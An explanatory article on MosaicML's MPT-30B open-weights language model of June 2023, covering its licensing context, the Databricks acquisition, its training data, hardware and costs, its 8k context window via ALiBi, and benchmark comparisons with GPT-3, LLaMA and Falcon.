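# MPT-30B: MosaicML's open language model of June 2023

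## What MosaicML released, and the open models of early 2023

MPT-30B is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The San Francisco startup MosaicML released it in three versions on 22 June 2023. MPT stands for "MosaicML Pretrained Transformer"; a transformer is the kind of neural network that most language models use. Naveen Rao, Hanlin Tang, Michael Carbin and Jonathan Frankle started the company in 2021. Rao was chief executive. Frankle led the scientific work on making neural networks cheaper to train, according to the Kempner Institute's *Generative AI Platform Developed by Kempner’s Jonathan Frankle Acquired by Databricks* (2023). The firm had 62 employees and $64 million in venture funding, Beltran reported in *Databricks says it’s buying MosaicML in a bid to ‘democratize A.I.’* (2023).

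The "30B" refers to the model's roughly 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its output. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that MosaicML wanted to surpass, has 175 billion. Language models read and write in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and a model's context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. MPT-30B has a context window of 8,192 tokens, usually shortened to "8k", compared with about 2,000 for the rival open models LLaMA and Falcon. *The Great Gatsby* is just under 68,000 tokens long, so about an eighth of the novel fits into MPT-30B's window.

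MosaicML's launch post, *MPT-30B*, now on the website of its later owner, Databricks, describes the purpose of each of the three versions. The plain MPT-30B is a base model, trained only to continue text. Given a question, it may answer it or continue with more questions, because both are plausible continuations. Developers therefore use base models mostly as a starting point for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. MosaicML fine-tuned the other two versions itself. MPT-30B-Instruct carries out single instructions, such as a request to summarise a document, and MPT-30B-Chat holds conversations over many turns. MosaicML allowed commercial use of the base model and Instruct, but released Chat for research only.

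MosaicML called the family open source, but "open weights" is the more exact term. It means that anyone can download the model's parameters, also called weights, whatever the licence permits and whether or not the training data is available. These distinctions mattered in practice in early 2023 because the well-known models differed less in capability than in what a company could lawfully do with them.

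### The choices open to a company that spring

OpenAI began offering GPT-3 in June 2020 through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to OpenAI's computers and receive text back. Businesses could pay to use the model this way, but they could not download it. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) explained why it had not released the model's weights. Sales would help pay for research, and the company could adjust access if an application turned out to be harmful, which it could not do once the weights were public.

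OpenAI kept a waiting list for its API until November 2021, when it let developers in supported countries sign up directly (OpenAI, 2021). It had also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). In January 2023 Microsoft made a managed version generally available to businesses, which could also apply to use the newer GPT-3.5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft makes Azure OpenAI Service generally available* (2023). Either way, customers had to send their text to a model on someone else's servers. MosaicML aimed its pitch at firms that disliked this. The company's examples were healthcare and banking, where firms may not want to hand their data to OpenAI (The Decoder, *MPT-30B*).

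Meta announced LLaMA, which looked like the obvious alternative, on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. MosaicML and others call the second largest LLaMA-30B, though Meta lists it at 33 billion. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) described a noncommercial licence and case-by-case access, mainly for researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories. Within a week someone had leaked the weights on 4chan, according to iiab.live's *LLaMA*, a copy of the Wikipedia article as it stood that May. Almost anyone could then get the files, but companies still had no right to build products on them.

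Falcon-40B came from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a state-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI's *Falcon-40B* dates its release to 25 May 2023. The institute promoted it as open source, for commercial use as well as research, but its first licence was an odd document. TII (2023) warned readers in the introductory note that it was "different to other 'open source' licenses", and the difference lay in the money:

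- Research and other use that brought in no revenue was free.
- Anyone who expected revenue from the model had to apply to TII in writing for permission.
- If TII agreed, it set a royalty rate, 10% unless it specified otherwise. The royalty fell due each year on whatever attributable revenue exceeded $1 million.

A company with $3 million of attributable revenue would have owed $200,000 at the default rate. Attributable revenue included indirect revenue, and the terms also applied to any new model trained on Falcon's output. For a startup, the royalty was perhaps less of a worry than having to ask TII first, since TII could refuse or set a higher rate.

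These terms lasted six days. On 31 May, TII moved the model to Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows commercial use without payment or prior permission, "in response to global demand for inclusive access to AI" (*UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free*, 2023). When MosaicML launched MPT-30B three weeks later, its licence for commercial use therefore still set it apart from LLaMA but no longer from Falcon-40B. Against Falcon, MosaicML instead emphasised its model's smaller size. It had chosen 30 billion parameters so that the model would run on a single 80-gigabyte Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, whereas Falcon-40B needed at least two.

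### What MosaicML sold, and why it gave models away

MosaicML made its money by selling companies software for building their own models and renting them the computers to run it on, charging by the minute for each chip. Customers could fine-tune an existing model on private data or train a new one from scratch, and they kept the resulting weights. SiliconANGLE's *MosaicML launches Inference to reduce enterprise generative AI deployment costs* (2023) dates the company's hosting service to 3 May 2023 ("inference" means running a finished model). A MosaicML press release, republished by its investor DCVC as *MosaicML launches Inference API and Foundation Series for Generative AI*, describes a starter tier of open models that MosaicML hosted itself and an enterprise tier for customers' own models.

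MosaicML released MPT-7B, the first of the free models, two days after the hosting service. It has 6.7 billion parameters and came with three fine-tuned versions: Instruct, Chat and StoryWriter, the last of which could take in about 65,000 tokens of fiction at a time. MosaicML's announcement, preserved as Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B*, said that training the base model took 9.5 days on 440 A100 chips and cost about $200,000. The run comes to roughly 100,000 chip-hours, and MosaicML then rented out that chip for $2 an hour, so the advertised cost is what a customer would have paid for the same run.

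The company was fairly open about this, and its announcement invited readers to think of MPT-7B "as a demonstration", built by a small team in a few weeks with the tools that customers used. On the day of release, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote in *Introducing MPT-7B* (2023) that MosaicML was releasing the models mainly to show how cheap and powerful its training service was, and he found the demonstration very convincing. In an interview for SiliconANGLE's *MosaicML releases open-source 30B parameter AI model for enterprise applications* (2023), Frankle said of MPT-30B, "In some sense, this is a demo track," and added that the company was already training models of this scale for customers. He also said that open source mattered to him as a question of values. There is no particular reason to doubt this, and both motives favored releasing the models.

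Free models also helped the business more directly, by giving its hosting service models to run. They came with the company's training code, LLM Foundry, so a developer who started with a free model was already using MosaicML's tools by the time the project needed rented chips. The developer didn't have to rent them from MosaicML, and some users must have gone elsewhere or never paid anyone. Rao seems to have thought the releases were still worthwhile. He told The Decoder that closed platforms such as OpenAI's were the real competition and that open-source projects were ultimately on the same team, though he granted that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, was still clearly better.

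MosaicML reported 3.3 million downloads of the MPT-7B family between 5 May and the launch of MPT-30B, in a press release carried by the trade site AIwire as *MosaicML Releases Open-Source MPT-30B LLMs* (2023). The figure shows wide interest in a commercially usable model within seven weeks, but it is a poor measure of how many people used one, since a single team can download the same files many times.

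According to MosaicML, on 22 June 2023 it charged $2.50 an hour for an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory and $5.00 for an H100, the newer and faster Nvidia chip on which it had finished training MPT-30B. It said a customer could fine-tune the model in hours for as little as a few hundred dollars. Rao said in VentureBeat's *MosaicML challenges OpenAI with its new open source language model* that the original training had cost $700,000.

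Sources disagree on the price of the hosted MPT-30B-Instruct. MosaicML's press release gives $0.005 per 1,000 tokens and calls this four to six times cheaper than comparable services such as OpenAI's DaVinci, a GPT-3 model. SiliconANGLE reported $0.002 and a tenfold saving on the same day. The higher price is more likely to be correct, because it comes directly from the company and the launch post also claims a fourfold saving.

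MosaicML named three customers at the launch. Replit, which runs an online programming environment, had used the training platform to build a code-writing model from its own data in three days. Scatter Lab, a chatbot company, had used the platform to train a model in English and Korean from scratch for a service with 1.5 million users. Navan, which makes software for business travel and expenses, was building its models on MPT. These accounts advertise the training service, and none mentions MPT-30B itself, which had only been released that day.

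### The sale to Databricks

On 26 June 2023, four days after the release, Databricks announced that it had agreed to buy MosaicML. Databricks, also based in San Francisco, sells software for storing and analysing company data. It was ten years old and far larger than MosaicML, with more than 5,500 employees and a 2021 valuation of $38 billion. Databricks (2023) put the price at about $1.3 billion, including retention packages to keep staff from leaving. Datta and Hu reported for Reuters that most of it was in stock. In *How Databricks CEO Justifies Paying $1.3 Billion for a Young AI Startup*, Holmes calculated that the price was 65 times MosaicML's annual recurring revenue of $20 million.

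Databricks and MosaicML agreed on terms for the sale more than three weeks before MPT-30B was released, so the sale was not a result of the release. The fullest account is Beltran's (2023) Fortune article, *Databricks wasn’t looking to buy, and MosaicML wasn’t selling*, which draws on interviews with both chief executives. Rao and Ali Ghodsi, who heads Databricks, first met on 30 March at an AI conference in San Francisco. Ghodsi proposed a purchase in May. He started at $500 million and had planned to walk away at $800 million. Rao countered that MosaicML could get a valuation above $1 billion from investors, and compared the deal to Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. On 29 May, while MPT-30B was still in training, Ghodsi signed a term sheet, an outline of the agreed terms, at $1.3 billion.

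It is harder to tell whether MPT-7B influenced the decision to buy MosaicML, because the model appeared shortly before Ghodsi approached the company. Neither man mentions it in Beltran's account. The announcement of 26 June does cite the MPT models and their downloads as proof of what MosaicML could do, so they were part of how Databricks presented the purchase.

Ghodsi attributed the deal to customer demand. He told VentureBeat, in *Databricks and MosaicML CEOs say $1.3 billion deal is about helping enterprises*, that customers had been asking for months how to create generative models they would own, and that MosaicML kept coming up as the company that helped with this. Many of MosaicML's customers already used Databricks. Replit had said publicly in April that it relied on both.

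Rao had been reluctant. He had turned down offers from large listed technology companies and, after four years at Intel, did not want to work in a big organisation again. He told Beltran that Databricks could offer a sales operation and the trust of large companies, which takes time to build and can't be bought with money alone. He also took it as a good sign that Ghodsi had personally sent him the link to their video call. Both men were speaking after the deal and had reason to make it sound natural, though the shared customers are documented.

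Databricks (2023) announced on 19 July that it had completed the purchase. MosaicML's 62 employees joined Databricks and kept their own offices. Databricks planned to build the training software into its data platform so that customers could train models close to where their data was stored. It said it would keep selling MosaicML's product separately in the meantime.

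## How the model was trained and given an 8k context window

MPT-30B has 48 layers and represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers. Each layer updates that list based on the tokens before it, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's version. Each layer has 64 attention heads, which do part of this updating. Each head computes how much weight a token should give to every earlier token, then mixes in information from them in those proportions. The dimensions come from Databricks' model card, a technical summary that accompanies the weights.

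The "30B" in the model's name is its approximate parameter count, which can be calculated from these dimensions. Each layer has four grids of 7,168 × 7,168 parameters for attention, and the equivalent of eight more for a second component that processes each token separately. The model also stores a list of 7,168 numbers for each of the 50,432 entries in its vocabulary.

- Layers: 12 × 48 × 7,168² ≈ 29.60 billion
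- Vocabulary: 50,432 × 7,168 ≈ 0.36 billion

That makes about 29.96 billion parameters, compared with 29.95 billion on the model card. Unlike GPT-3, MPT-30B has no parameters for word positions, because it handles word order with a fixed rule, ALiBi.

The model fits on a single 80-gigabyte A100 because its weights take up 60 gigabytes at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Rounding them to 8 bits halves this to 30 gigabytes, which fits on the 40-gigabyte A100. The chip also needs memory for generating text, when the model keeps two lists of 7,168 numbers per layer for every token in its window. At 16 bits, these take up about 11 gigabytes for a full 8,192 tokens. The larger chip has 20 gigabytes to spare, but the smaller one has only about 10, so the longest inputs might not have fit.

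### The training data

MosaicML drew the first trillion tokens from ten public datasets, nearly the same mix it had used for MPT-7B.

| Source | Share of training | Passes over the source |
|---|---|---|
| mC4, English web pages | 33.5% | 0.14 |
| C4, English web pages with near-duplicates removed | 29.9% | 2.98 |
| The Stack, selected programming languages | 10.0% | 0.22 |
| RedPajama, web pages from Common Crawl | 8.5% | 0.10 |
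| The Stack, Markdown files | 4.5% | 0.42 |
| RedPajama, Wikipedia | 4.0% | 8.21 |
| Semantic Scholar, research papers | 3.3% | 0.67 |
| RedPajama-Books | 3.0% | 1.15 |
| RedPajama, scientific preprints | 1.9% | 0.68 |
| RedPajama, Stack Exchange | 1.4% | 0.68 |

Web pages make up 72% of the mix. Code makes up 10% if only program files are counted, 14.5% with Markdown (a simple formatting language that programmers use for documentation), and nearly 16% if the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange, many of which are about programming, are also included. The last column shows how far MosaicML departed from sampling the datasets in proportion to their size. The model was trained on about eight passes through Wikipedia but only a seventh of mC4. RedPajama-Books, later the subject of a copyright suit, supplied 30 billion tokens, slightly more than one full pass.

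MosaicML split text into tokens with a tokenizer from EleutherAI, an open research group. The tokenizer has single tokens for runs of several spaces, so indented code takes up less of the context window than it would with GPT-2's tokenizer.

### From A100s to H100s

Training went through three stages on three sets of chips:

1. 440 A100s, in batches of 1,760 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long.
2. 216 A100s, in batches of 1,728 sequences of the same length.
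3. 256 H100s, in batches of 512 sequences, each 8,192 tokens long.

A batch is the text a model processes between one adjustment of its parameters and the next. All three batch sizes were between 3.5 and 4.2 million tokens, so the training procedure stayed much the same while the hardware changed. The chips in the first two stages had 40 gigabytes of memory each, far too little to hold the model during training, when the chips must also store numbers that record how each parameter should change. MosaicML therefore used software that splits the model across all the chips.

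The A100 stages covered 1 trillion tokens and took about two months. According to Databricks' launch post, MosaicML moved between clusters as hardware became available. Its first 256 H100s, rented from the cloud company CoreWeave, arrived in mid-June, and within days MosaicML had moved the run to them for the last 50 billion tokens. At the speed MosaicML reported, those tokens would have taken a little more than a day, which explains how the company could still release the model on June 22.

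MosaicML emphasized this last stage in its publicity. Its press release, on AIwire, had "Trained on H100s" in the headline and called MPT-30B the first publicly known language model trained on these chips. The headline alone would mislead a reader, because the H100s handled only 50 billion of 1,050 billion tokens, or just under 5%. MosaicML did disclose that their use was partial. The press release includes the words "in part", and the launch post calls the model "(partially) trained on H100 GPUs".

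The move raised throughput per chip by a factor of 2.44 but lowered model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that goes into training the model, from over 46% to over 35%. MFU fell because peak speed rose more than actual speed. Nvidia gives peak speeds at 16-bit precision of 312 trillion operations per second for the A100 and 989 trillion for the H100. The A100s were therefore doing about 0.46 × 312 = 144 trillion useful operations per second each, and the H100s about 0.35 × 989 = 346 trillion. The ratio is 2.4, in line with MosaicML's measurement.

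Databricks' *Benchmarking Large Language Models on NVIDIA H100 GPUs with CoreWeave (Part 1)*, an account of MosaicML's early tests, points to memory speed as the reason the H100s fell short of their peak. The H100 does 16-bit arithmetic 3.2 times as fast as the A100, but moves data to and from memory only 1.6 times as fast. Multiplying large grids of numbers, the bulk of the work, benefits from the faster arithmetic, but many smaller steps are limited mainly by memory speed. If an A100 spent two-thirds of its time on the multiplications and one-third on the other steps, an ideal H100 would be 1 ÷ (0.667/3.2 + 0.333/1.6) = 2.4 times as fast. That split is illustrative, but MosaicML measured a similar speedup of 2.2 times in tests on eight chips. The software was also new, and the company expected the H100's advantage to grow.

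An H100 cost twice as much per hour as an A100 at MosaicML's prices, so a 2.44-fold speedup cut the cost per token by about 18%.

### What the run cost

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations (FLOPs) per parameter per token, so 1 trillion tokens required about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOPs. At 144 trillion FLOPs per second per chip, that is about 348,000 chip-hours. This would take 33 days on the full 440 A100s or 67 days on the smaller cluster of 216, which fits the two months that MosaicML reported. At the launch price of $2.50 per chip-hour, it would cost about $870,000. The H100 stage adds perhaps $36,000.

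The $700,000 that Rao gave VentureBeat is lower, most likely because of the hourly price. At $2 an hour, the rate MosaicML used for its MPT-7B cost figure in May, the A100 stages come to $696,000. Rao didn't show the calculation, so this explanation is a guess, though the figures match closely. An older estimate is in a similar range. In a post from autumn 2022, now on Databricks' site, MosaicML put the cost of training a 30-billion-parameter model on 610 billion tokens at under $500,000, which scales up to at most $820,000 for a trillion tokens.

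These are all rental prices for a single successful run, and they exclude salaries, trial runs and data preparation. In the launch post, MosaicML also offered customers a run of their own on 1 trillion tokens in under two weeks. At the speeds above, that would take more than 1,000 A100s or about 430 H100s, considerably more than MosaicML had used.

### Stretching the window from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens

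Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so a window four times as long requires sixteen times as many comparisons. A straightforward program writes all the results to the chip's main memory, which would take more than 8 gigabytes for a single layer of MPT-30B processing one 8,192-token sequence.

FlashAttention avoids this. Tri Dao and colleagues, who introduced it in *FlashAttention* (2022), observed that attention programs lose much of their time moving data between a chip's large, slow memory and its small, fast one. Their method loads the data into the fast memory in blocks, processes each block there, and never writes out the full grid of comparisons. The results are exact. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that FlashAttention runs two to three times as fast as standard code and that its memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text. The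 number of comparisons still grows with the square of the length, so FlashAttention makes long windows practical, but they still require a lot of computation.

The other difficulty is word order. Attention by itself treats the earlier tokens as an unordered collection, so a model needs some extra signal to tell it where each one stands. GPT-3 learned a separate list of numbers for each position up to 2,048, and has nothing to use for position 2,049. ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", does without position numbers altogether. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, proposed lowering each attention score in proportion to distance:

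score = (q · k) / √d − m × distance

In this formula, q is a list of numbers representing the kind of information relevant to the current token, and k is a list representing the kind of information available from an earlier token. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results gives q · k, which is high when the two lists match. Each list has d entries, which is 112 in MPT-30B (7,168 divided among 64 heads). Distance is how many tokens back the earlier token is, and m is a fixed number that sets how steeply the penalty grows with distance. The head then converts scores into weights with an exponential function, so each point of penalty divides a token's weight by about 2.7.

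Each head has a different m. Under the paper's rule for 64 heads, the values run from 2^(−1/8), about 0.92, down to 2^(−8), or 1/256, each about 8% smaller than the last. The largest and smallest values have very different effects, as the table shows. It gives the weight of an earlier token as a share of what it would get with no penalty.

| Tokens back | Near-sighted head (m ≈ 0.92) | Far-sighted head (m = 1/256) |
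|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 96% |
| 256 | practically zero | 37% |
| 2,048 | practically zero | 0.03% |
| 8,191 | practically zero | about 1 in 80 trillion |

The attention head with the steepest distance penalty can use only the last few words. The head with the gentlest penalty can easily use several paragraphs, but at the far end of an 8k window its penalty is 32 points, which a token could overcome only with an exceptionally good match. Information can also travel through MPT-30B's 48 layers, because a token can pick up something from a thousand tokens back in one layer and pass it on in the next. The formula still strongly favors recent text.

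In return, ALiBi lets a model keep working on text longer than the sequences it was trained on. Press and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with ALiBi on sequences of 1,024 tokens and tested it on 2,048. It predicted text as well as a model with conventional position signals trained on the full 2,048, and training was 11% faster. The ALiBi model's predictions were best at about twice the training length and remained good up to 10,000 tokens, whereas the conventional model got worse as soon as the text exceeded its training length by one token.

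This is weaker evidence for long windows than it looks. When researchers cut a test text into separate chunks, the model has to predict the first words of each chunk with almost no context. Longer chunks mean fewer of these predictions, so the average score improves even if the model ignores distant text. Press and colleagues found that this effect largely explained ALiBi's advantage. The launch post's claim that MPT-30B "can handle arbitrarily long context windows via ALiBi or with fine-tuning" is therefore true mainly in the sense that the model will keep producing sensible text. The model card makes a more modest claim, and its example raises the limit to 16,384 tokens, twice the training length.

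MosaicML evidently didn't want to rely on ALiBi alone, so it trained the model on long sequences in the H100 stage. It used a combination of two mixes drawn from the original ten sources. One resembled the first-stage mix but had 2.5 times the relative share of code, and the other contained only texts of at least 4,096 tokens. The second mix probably mattered because MosaicML built its training examples by joining texts from the same source end to end until they filled the sequence. With ordinary web pages, an 8,192-token example could be a string of unrelated short articles, and a model learns little about long-range connections from those.

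### Two tests of the window in 2023

A week after MPT-30B came out, LMSYS Org, the research group behind the Vicuna chatbot, published a comparison titled *How Long Can Open-Source LLMs Truly Promise on Context Length?* It introduced a set of tests, LongEval, and the group's own model, LongChat-13B, a fine-tuned LLaMA with a 16,384-token window. In the easier test, a chatbot had to name the first topic of a long conversation that covered several. In the harder one, it had to find the number attached to one named line among many similar lines.

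In the summary at the top of its post, LMSYS claimed that LongChat-13B was up to twice as accurate at retrieval as other open models, including MPT-30B-Chat. But the two models have identical ratings in the final table: three stars out of three for generating text, three for the easier kind of retrieval and two for the harder kind. The "up to twice" figure seems to refer to the other models. LMSYS reported that MPT-7B-StoryWriter barely reached 50% on the topic test at 16,000 tokens and that the Chinese model ChatGLM2-6B got 46% at 6,000, but it reported no such failure for MPT-30B-Chat. Each model was rated at its own advertised context length, though, so LongChat earned the same rating on inputs twice as long. LMSYS called the ratings qualitative and warned against using LongEval as the only measure.

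*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports the more careful test. The researchers gave each model 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a set of short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. A search system had ranked the other passages as highly relevant, but they lacked the answer. The researchers varied the position of the passage that contained it. For reference, MPT-30B-Instruct answered 31.5% of the questions correctly with no passages and 81.9% with only the right one.

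| Passages | Average length in tokens | Answer in first passage | Lowest score in between | Answer in last passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,500 | 60.2% | 56.2% | 59.7% |
| 20 | 2,962 | 53.7% | 51.8% | 56.3% |
| 30 | 4,427 | 51.6% | 49.0% | 54.1% |

Accuracy was lowest when the answer lay mid-context, the pattern that gave "Lost in the Middle" its title. But the answer's position affected MPT-30B-Instruct much less than irrelevant passages did. Moving the answer lowered its accuracy by four or five points, while GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 22 in the 20-passage test, from 75.8% to 53.8%. Adding nine irrelevant passages lowered MPT-30B-Instruct's accuracy from 81.9% to around 60%. That input would have fitted into the original 2,048-token window, so the extension to 8k can't be the main cause. The model was poor at ignoring plausible but useless text, and a longer window gave users room to supply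 more of it.

The passages filled only about half the window on average. Liu and colleagues came closer to the limit with a simpler task, in which the model had to look up one random identifier in a long list of pairs. A list of 140 pairs took up about 7,600 of MPT-30B's 8,192 tokens, and the model again did worst when the relevant pair was in the middle. Putting the question before the list as well as after it brought every model in the study close to a perfect score. These models process text from left to right, so a question that comes only at the end can't affect how they process the list. Repeating the question barely helped with the Wikipedia passages.

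Instruction fine-tuning was one possible cause of the effect, because the examples usually put the instruction at the start and might teach a model to favour that part of its input. Liu and colleagues checked this by running the base MPT-30B on the same questions. It scored lower than Instruct at every position and showed the same dip in the middle. The gap between its best and worst positions was nearly 10 points, compared with about 4 for Instruct, so fine-tuning had, if anything, reduced the effect.

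The researchers later extended the comparison to Llama 2, which Meta released that July. The versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters did worse when the answer was in the middle, with or without fine-tuning, while the 7-billion version did best when the answer came last. GPT-4, tested on a smaller sample of the questions, was the most accurate model, but it also did worse when the answer was in the middle.

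## Comparison with GPT-3, LLaMA and Falcon, and the model's standing since

When MosaicML launched MPT-30B, it claimed that the model was better than GPT-3, slightly worse than LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B on text, and significantly better than both at programming. The Decoder noted at the time that such claims were difficult to verify. Meta and Hugging Face, which hosts the model's weights, later published scores for all three open models. Their results mostly support MosaicML's ranking, but put MPT-30B further behind on text and not as far ahead on code.

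### The claim to have beaten GPT-3

MosaicML compared MPT-30B with GPT-3 on nine zero-shot tests, in which the prompt contains no worked examples, and MPT-30B scored higher on six. According to the launch post on Databricks' site, MosaicML took GPT-3's scores from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the model, and didn't run GPT-3 itself.

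Two later papers allow a similar comparison. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) also reprinted GPT-3's scores, and *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gave zero-shot scores for MPT-30B. Seven tests appear in both papers.

| Test | What it asks for | MPT-30B | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes/no answers about a passage | 79.0 | 60.5 |
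| ARC-Easy | Answers to easier school science questions | 76.5 | 68.8 |
| HellaSwag | The most plausible continuation of a text | 79.9 | 78.9 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical know-how | 81.9 | 81.0 |
| WinoGrande | Who or what an ambiguous word refers to | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | Answers to harder school science questions | 50.6 | 51.4 |
| OpenBookQA | Use of elementary science facts | 52.0 | 57.6 |

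MPT-30B wins five of the seven tests, about the same proportion as in MosaicML's comparison, but three of those wins are by a point or less. Differences in method can easily change scores by more than that. Almazrouei and colleagues tested Falcon-40B on OpenBookQA in several ways. It scored 48.0 with a standard prompt, 61.2 when the prompt listed the possible answers, and 43.2 when they instead corrected for how likely each answer was regardless of the question. Comparisons that use copied scores have this problem because the two teams may have set up the same test differently. The results suggest that MPT-30B roughly matched GPT-3 on most of these tests and clearly beat it on a couple. GPT-3 was also known to improve when its prompt included a few examples, which zero-shot tests leave out.

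These comparisons do not cover the OpenAI models that most customers were considering in June 2023. Brown and colleagues had tested GPT-3 without any fine-tuning, but by 2023 OpenAI's main models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which scored much higher than MPT-30B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, Touvron and colleagues listed 70.0 for GPT-3.5, 86.4 for GPT-4 and 46.9 for MPT-30B. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the scores were 57.1, 92.0 and 15.2 respectively.

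In its press release, carried by AIwire, MosaicML limited the claim to "the originally published GPT-3". But it also promised businesses "GPT-3 quality models", which a reader in 2023 could easily have taken to mean something close to ChatGPT. Touvron and colleagues distinguished the two more clearly, writing that several open models already matched GPT-3 but none was a suitable substitute for a finished product such as ChatGPT.

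### How much compute each model used

MosaicML also pointed out that it had needed only 60% of GPT-3's training compute. The figure comes from the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × training tokens, which gives the following totals:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOPs | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 1.7 |
| LLaMA-30B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.73 × 10²³ | 43 |
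| Falcon-40B | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 2.40 × 10²³ | 25 |
| MPT-30B | 30 billion | 1.05 trillion | 1.89 × 10²³ | 35 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 0.78 × 10²³ | 77 |

The last column helps explain how MPT-30B could match GPT-3 at a sixth of its size. When OpenAI trained GPT-3, researchers thought extra compute should go mainly into more parameters. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that the amount of training text should grow along with the model. MPT-30B was trained on about 3.5 times as many tokens as GPT-3, and the other developers had also adopted this approach. Almazrouei and colleagues reported that Falcon-40B also beat GPT-3 with less compute, so MosaicML's result was good but not unusual for 2023.

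The press release called the cost of training MPT-30B "orders of magnitude lower" than estimates for GPT-3. A 40% cut in compute would explain very little of that difference. The rest would have to come from cheaper computing or from overestimates of GPT-3's cost.

### LLaMA and Falcon on text

MosaicML conceded in its launch post that LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B were "slightly higher in text capabilities", and attributed this to their larger training budgets. By the formula above, LLaMA-30B used 1.44 times as much compute as MPT-30B, and Falcon-40B 1.27 times as much.

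Touvron and colleagues tested all three models in July 2023 as part of Meta's launch of Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA. Meta had an interest in making its own models look good, but for the MPT and Falcon models it used the higher of its own score and any published one, which if anything favoured the competitors. The table includes the smaller LLaMA-13B because its scores are close to MPT-30B's.

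| Category | MPT-30B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-30B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 64.9 | 66.1 | 70.0 | 69.2 |
| World knowledge | 50.0 | 52.6 | 58.4 | 56.7 |
| Reading comprehension | 64.7 | 62.3 | 67.6 | 65.7 |
| Mathematics | 9.1 | 10.9 | 21.4 | 12.6 |
| MMLU | 46.9 | 46.9 | 57.8 | 55.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 38.0 | 37.0 | 39.8 | 37.1 |
| AGI Eval (standardised exams) | 33.8 | 33.9 | 41.7 | 37.0 |
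| Code | 28.9 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 15.2 |

MPT-30B trailed LLaMA-30B by 8 points on world knowledge and 11 on MMLU, which is more than "slightly". The word is fair for reading comprehension and BIG-Bench Hard, where MPT-30B narrowly beat Falcon-40B.

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard shows the same pattern. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that the leaderboard tests every model the same way, running EleutherAI's software on its own computers. MPT-30B averaged 52.77 over six tests, according to the model card from Databricks, and Falcon-40B averaged 58.07 on the same six, according to Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results*. LLaMA-30B averaged 56.96 on those six. Hugging Face lists a lower average for it, 49.73, because that figure includes a seventh test on which it scored only 6.33. The MMLU scores were 48.00 for MPT-30B, 56.89 for Falcon-40B and 58.45 for LLaMA-30B.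 These are all within two points of Meta's figures, so the gap on that test is well established.

The maths results are much less consistent. On the leaderboard, MPT-30B scored 16.91 on GSM8K and LLaMA-30B scored 14.86. Meta reported a similar score for MPT-30B, 15.2, but 35.6 for LLaMA-30B. The leaderboard put five worked examples in the prompt and Meta put eight, but this can hardly explain the difference in LLaMA-30B's scores, since MPT-30B and Falcon-40B scored about the same in both tests. MPT-30B's lead over LLaMA-30B may well be an artefact of the leaderboard's set-up.

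MosaicML's explanation for MPT-30B's weaker text scores, that LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B used more compute, is only partly convincing. More compute generally produces a better model. But LLaMA-13B was about as good on text as MPT-30B with only 41% as much compute. If compute were the main factor, MPT-30B should have been well ahead of it.

The code in MPT-30B's training data left less room for text, but it probably doesn't explain the model's relatively weak results. Code made up at most about 16% of the data, and the compute spent on the rest was still about twice LLaMA-13B's total. In experiments with much smaller models, Almazrouei and colleagues found that a limited amount of code did little harm to performance in English. They also found that LLaMA's method for encoding word order had at most a small advantage over ALiBi, so ALiBi probably doesn't explain the results either.

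The most likely remaining cause is the choice and filtering of the training text. Almazrouei and colleagues considered data far more important to task performance than changes in a model's design. This explanation is still a guess, and testing it would mean training the same model again on different text, at a cost of several hundred thousand dollars.

### Programming

MosaicML measured programming ability with HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. In each, the model gets the start of a function and a description of what it should do, and must write the rest. The finished function then runs on a series of test cases, which average 9.6 per problem according to *WizardCoder* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2023). The usual score, pass@1, is the share of problems a model solves with a single attempt.

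| Model | HumanEval, pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | 0.6% |
| LLaMA-30B | 21.7% |
| MPT-30B (base) | 25.0% |
| StarCoder | 33.6% |
| MPT-30B-Chat | 37.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.1% |
| WizardCoder 15B | 57.3% |
| GPT-4 | 67.0% |

MosaicML reported the score for Chat, Touvron and colleagues reported the scores for the three base models at the top, and Luo and colleagues reported the others. StarCoder is an open model built for programming. WizardCoder 15B is a version of StarCoder that researchers at Microsoft and Hong Kong Baptist University fine-tuned on increasingly difficult programming exercises.

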